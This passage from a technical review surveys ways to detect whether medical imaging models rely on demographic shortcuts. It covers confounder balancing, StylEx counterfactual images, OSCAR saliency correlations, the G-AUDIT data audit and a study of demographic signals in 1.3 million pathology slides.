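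It is also unclear whether cropping changed what the disease models learned. If the new race layer was trained only on MIMIC-CXR, a lower score on CheXpert could mean that this layer transferred less well to another hospital, which would fit the unchanged score on MIMIC-CXR. Running the ImageNet network on the same cropped images would be a useful control. If race also became harder to predict from that network's features, cropping would simply have removed information from the images.

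### Changing the patients and leaving the images intact

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy and colleagues (2022) studied echocardiograms (ultrasound recordings of the heart). They left the images intact and changed the balance of confounders in the data. Confounders here are factors, such as age, that differ between demographic groups and affect how the images look.

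In CheXpert, White patients are 64 years old on average and Black patients 56, with a standard deviation of 17 years in both groups. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the X-rays, age alone would separate the groups with an AUC of 0.63. A network that can estimate age from an image can therefore predict race to some extent without any other racial cue. If performance drops when researchers match the two groups by age, the network was probably relying partly on age.

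This design avoids the unfamiliar images that masking and blurring produce, and it tests a specific cause. But researchers can balance only the variables the hospital recorded, and balancing usually shrinks the dataset. The test also does not show which part of the image indicates the patient's age. Like the degradation tests, it examines a classifier trained on demographic labels. Lotter's work on X-ray acquisition came closer to testing what information a diagnostic model uses, because correcting for acquisition differences reduced bias in the diagnoses.

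### Counterfactual images

A *counterfactual image* shows what a picture would look like with one feature changed. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes StylEx, a method for producing such images for a given classifier. An encoder turns a real image into a set of numbers, and a generator rebuilds the image from them. During training, the rebuilt image must resemble the original and get a similar score from the classifier, so the generator learns to reproduce details that affect the score.

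The researchers then raise or lower one number at a time and record how the classifier's prediction changes. They rank the numbers by how often the predicted probability changes by more than 0.15. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then views the altered images and tries to name the feature that changed.

For a classifier that predicts sex from retinal photographs, the method showed that more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made the answer "male" more likely. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel thought that differences in pigmentation or short-sightedness between the men and women in UK Biobank might explain this. Pigmentation seems less likely, because the retinal pigment score of Rajesh and colleagues did not differ by sex in UK Biobank, although the score ignores lightness.

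One of the few hints that a model trained to detect disease uses demographic cues comes from a classifier for low haemoglobin. When an image generator made the eyeliner in photographs of the eye thicker and denser, the predicted probabilities of low haemoglobin and of the person being female both rose. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier may have learned to treat make-up as a sign of the condition.

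The method's main weakness is that the panel can name only the differences it notices. A generated image may also differ in other ways, and the classifier may be reacting to those. Researchers could check this by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner. *Explaining in Style* (2021), the paper that introduced StylEx, also warns that a change in the classifier's output may reflect biases in its training rather than a true relationship with the label.

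Identifying a feature also doesn't explain why the model uses it. In chest X-rays, higher collarbones made the classifier less likely to classify a patient as Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because collarbones tend to look higher in portable images taken at the bedside, and they thought these images would be more common among Black patients, since Black Americans are hospitalised more often. The researchers then pointed out that White patients were over-represented among the portable images in this dataset. That may explain the result, but it needs a separate test because it was proposed after the result was known.

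Generators can also show how images differ between groups without explaining a particular disease model. *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs* (2023) uses one to show differences by race in CheXpert. The generated images can suggest what a model might learn from the dataset, but they don't show what a given model has learned.

### Comparing maps for disease and sex

If a disease model uses sex as a shortcut, it may rely on the same parts of the image as a model trained to predict sex. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) based a test called OSCAR on this idea in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. OSCAR compares the disease model with a model that predicts sex and with a second disease model, trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women.

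The researchers make a saliency map for every test image and model, divide each map into blocks and rank the blocks by importance. They take each block's median rank across all images and calculate how similar the rankings of the three models are. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between the disease model and the sex model, *r*₂ that between the disease model and the balanced model, and *r*₃ that between the sex model and the balanced model. The result is the partial correlation

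*r* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

Correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give a value of 0.58. A high value means that the disease model and the sex model share a focus that the disease does not explain.

To test OSCAR, Achara and colleagues trained disease models on CheXpert images in which sex strongly predicted pleural effusion. In 99.5% of the images, the patient was either a woman with effusion or a man without it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they added more women without effusion and men with it. OSCAR therefore responds to a very strong shortcut.

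The same experiment supports Glocker's objection. For one network design, ResNet-50, sex could be predicted from the biased model's features with an AUC of 0.92 and from the balanced model's with an AUC of 0.91, although only the biased model's training strongly favoured using it. Achara and colleagues conclude that encoding an attribute is not a reliable sign that a model uses it. Their results for another design, InceptionV3, are less clear, with AUCs of 0.88 for the biased model and 0.76 for the balanced one.

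They also removed the direction in the biased models' features that best predicted sex, and the models classified as well as before. Internal features, like cues in an image, can be redundant, so the models may still have used information about sex from other features.

OSCAR's main weakness is that it compares the image regions models rely on without identifying the cues they use there. Breast tissue and pleural effusion can both appear over the lower lungs, so two models may rely on the same region for different reasons. The balanced model only partly corrects for this. The maps are also coarse, as in the saliency test on chest X-rays. For ResNet-50, the software enlarges a 7 × 7 grid of Grad-CAM values and divides the enlarged map into many more than 49 blocks. Neighbouring blocks are therefore not independent, and a significance test that shuffles them individually will overstate the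 evidence.

In a more direct test, Achara and colleagues intervened on the regions that OSCAR identifies. They reduced the influence of shortcut regions inside the trained networks, strengthened that of disease regions, and measured accuracy in the combination of sex and diagnosis that the model handled worst. On chest X-rays, this accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for ResNet-50 and fell from 35% to 33% for InceptionV3. The intervention worked much better on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75% for ResNet-50, while randomly shifted maps left it at 21% on average. OSCAR seems more useful when a shortcut has a fixed place in the image.

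Averaging over a whole dataset can also hide shortcuts that affect only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the maps for each image and grouped similar ones. They found several distinct patterns within single datasets, and error rates differed between them.

### Auditing the data before training

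Researchers can also look for likely shortcuts before they train a disease model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure called G-AUDIT that measures two properties of every recorded attribute. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and *detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

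Utility and detectability are both measured as mutual information, which Rong and colleagues used to describe what a mask reveals. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the diagnosis, and detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and the network's prediction of it. If the disease itself changes the image, the researchers train separate networks for each diagnosis, because otherwise a network could recognise the disease and infer the attribute from that.

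They tested the procedure on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the diagnosis. These scores include a correction for chance:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
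| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The strongest candidates were technical attributes, which an audit limited to demographic attributes would have missed. Image height and width probably reflect the camera or the clinic. The network could still predict the original dimensions after the researchers resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so resizing does not remove all traces of them. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but was unrelated to the diagnosis in this collection, so using it by itself would have been of little help to a model.

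To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to the diagnosis about as strongly as the real attributes were, and then reversed the link in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2 in this deliberately extreme case, where the mark was perfectly detectable and the link was completely reversed.

Measured by mutual information, the shortcut in OSCAR's most biased training set is far stronger than the one in the MIMIC-CXR data used by Glocker and colleagues, so a method that detects the OSCAR shortcut may well miss the MIMIC-CXR one. Knowing the patient's sex removes 0.95 of 1 bit of uncertainty in the OSCAR set, while knowing whether a patient is Black removes about 0.007 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR.

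G-AUDIT identifies attributes that a model could use as shortcuts, but it does not test whether a model uses them. It can test only recorded attributes, and because it tests them one at a time, it can miss attributes that are informative only in combination. An attribute can also score high for a legitimate reason, such as being a symptom of the disease, so someone with medical knowledge has to interpret the results. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version, included a more direct check that involved training hundreds of models. It reports that the procedure reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that biased them.

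### Sex, age and race in 1.3 million pathology slides

Demographic information is also widespread in microscope slides of tissue. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1,302,440 slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. They used an existing pathology network, without further training, to turn small tiles of each slide into numbers. For each organ, they trained a second network to weigh and combine the tiles to predict sex, age group or self-reported race.

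| Attribute | Organs tested | Mean AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 0.828 | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.970 (stomach) |
| Age group | 25 | 0.733 | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.882 (breast) |
| Self-reported race | 25 | 0.662 | 0.526 (pancreas) | 0.793 (skin) |

The test for sex left out organs such as the prostate and ovary, which reveal the patient's sex by themselves. Scores differed greatly between the remaining organs, which is evidence against a single cue that is equally visible in every tissue, such as a feature of all cell nuclei. But the organs also differed in the number of slides and in why doctors took the samples, and both could affect the scores.

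Differences in diagnosis explain only a small part of the results. When Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the AUC fell by an average of 0.010 for sex and 0.012 for race. In a stricter test, they trained new models on small groups of cases with similar diagnoses, and the average AUC dropped to 0.697 for sex and 0.594 for race. Most of that drop came from training on small groups, because models trained on groups formed without regard to diagnosis averaged 0.702 and 0.607. The grouping relied on the wording of pathology reports, so finer differences in disease could remain.

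The team then used a language model to search the literature for possible causes. For sex in stomach tissue, the candidates include differences in cancer type and in reactions to infection with *Helicobacter pylori*. For race in skin, they include pigment in the outer layer, but also where on the body the sample came from and how readily doctors take biopsies from patients of different races. Chen and colleagues present these as hypotheses and did not test them.

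Skin would be a good place to start, because an earlier study by the same group traced part of the racial signal to its outer layer. Researchers could measure the pigment in that layer, match patients for pigment, body site and diagnosis, and retrain the race classifier. If the AUC stayed near 0.79, none of those three could be the main explanation for the classifier's performance. To test whether a model uses pigment, they would need one that diagnoses skin disease. They could digitally lighten or darken the pigment in its images and count how often the diagnosis changes.
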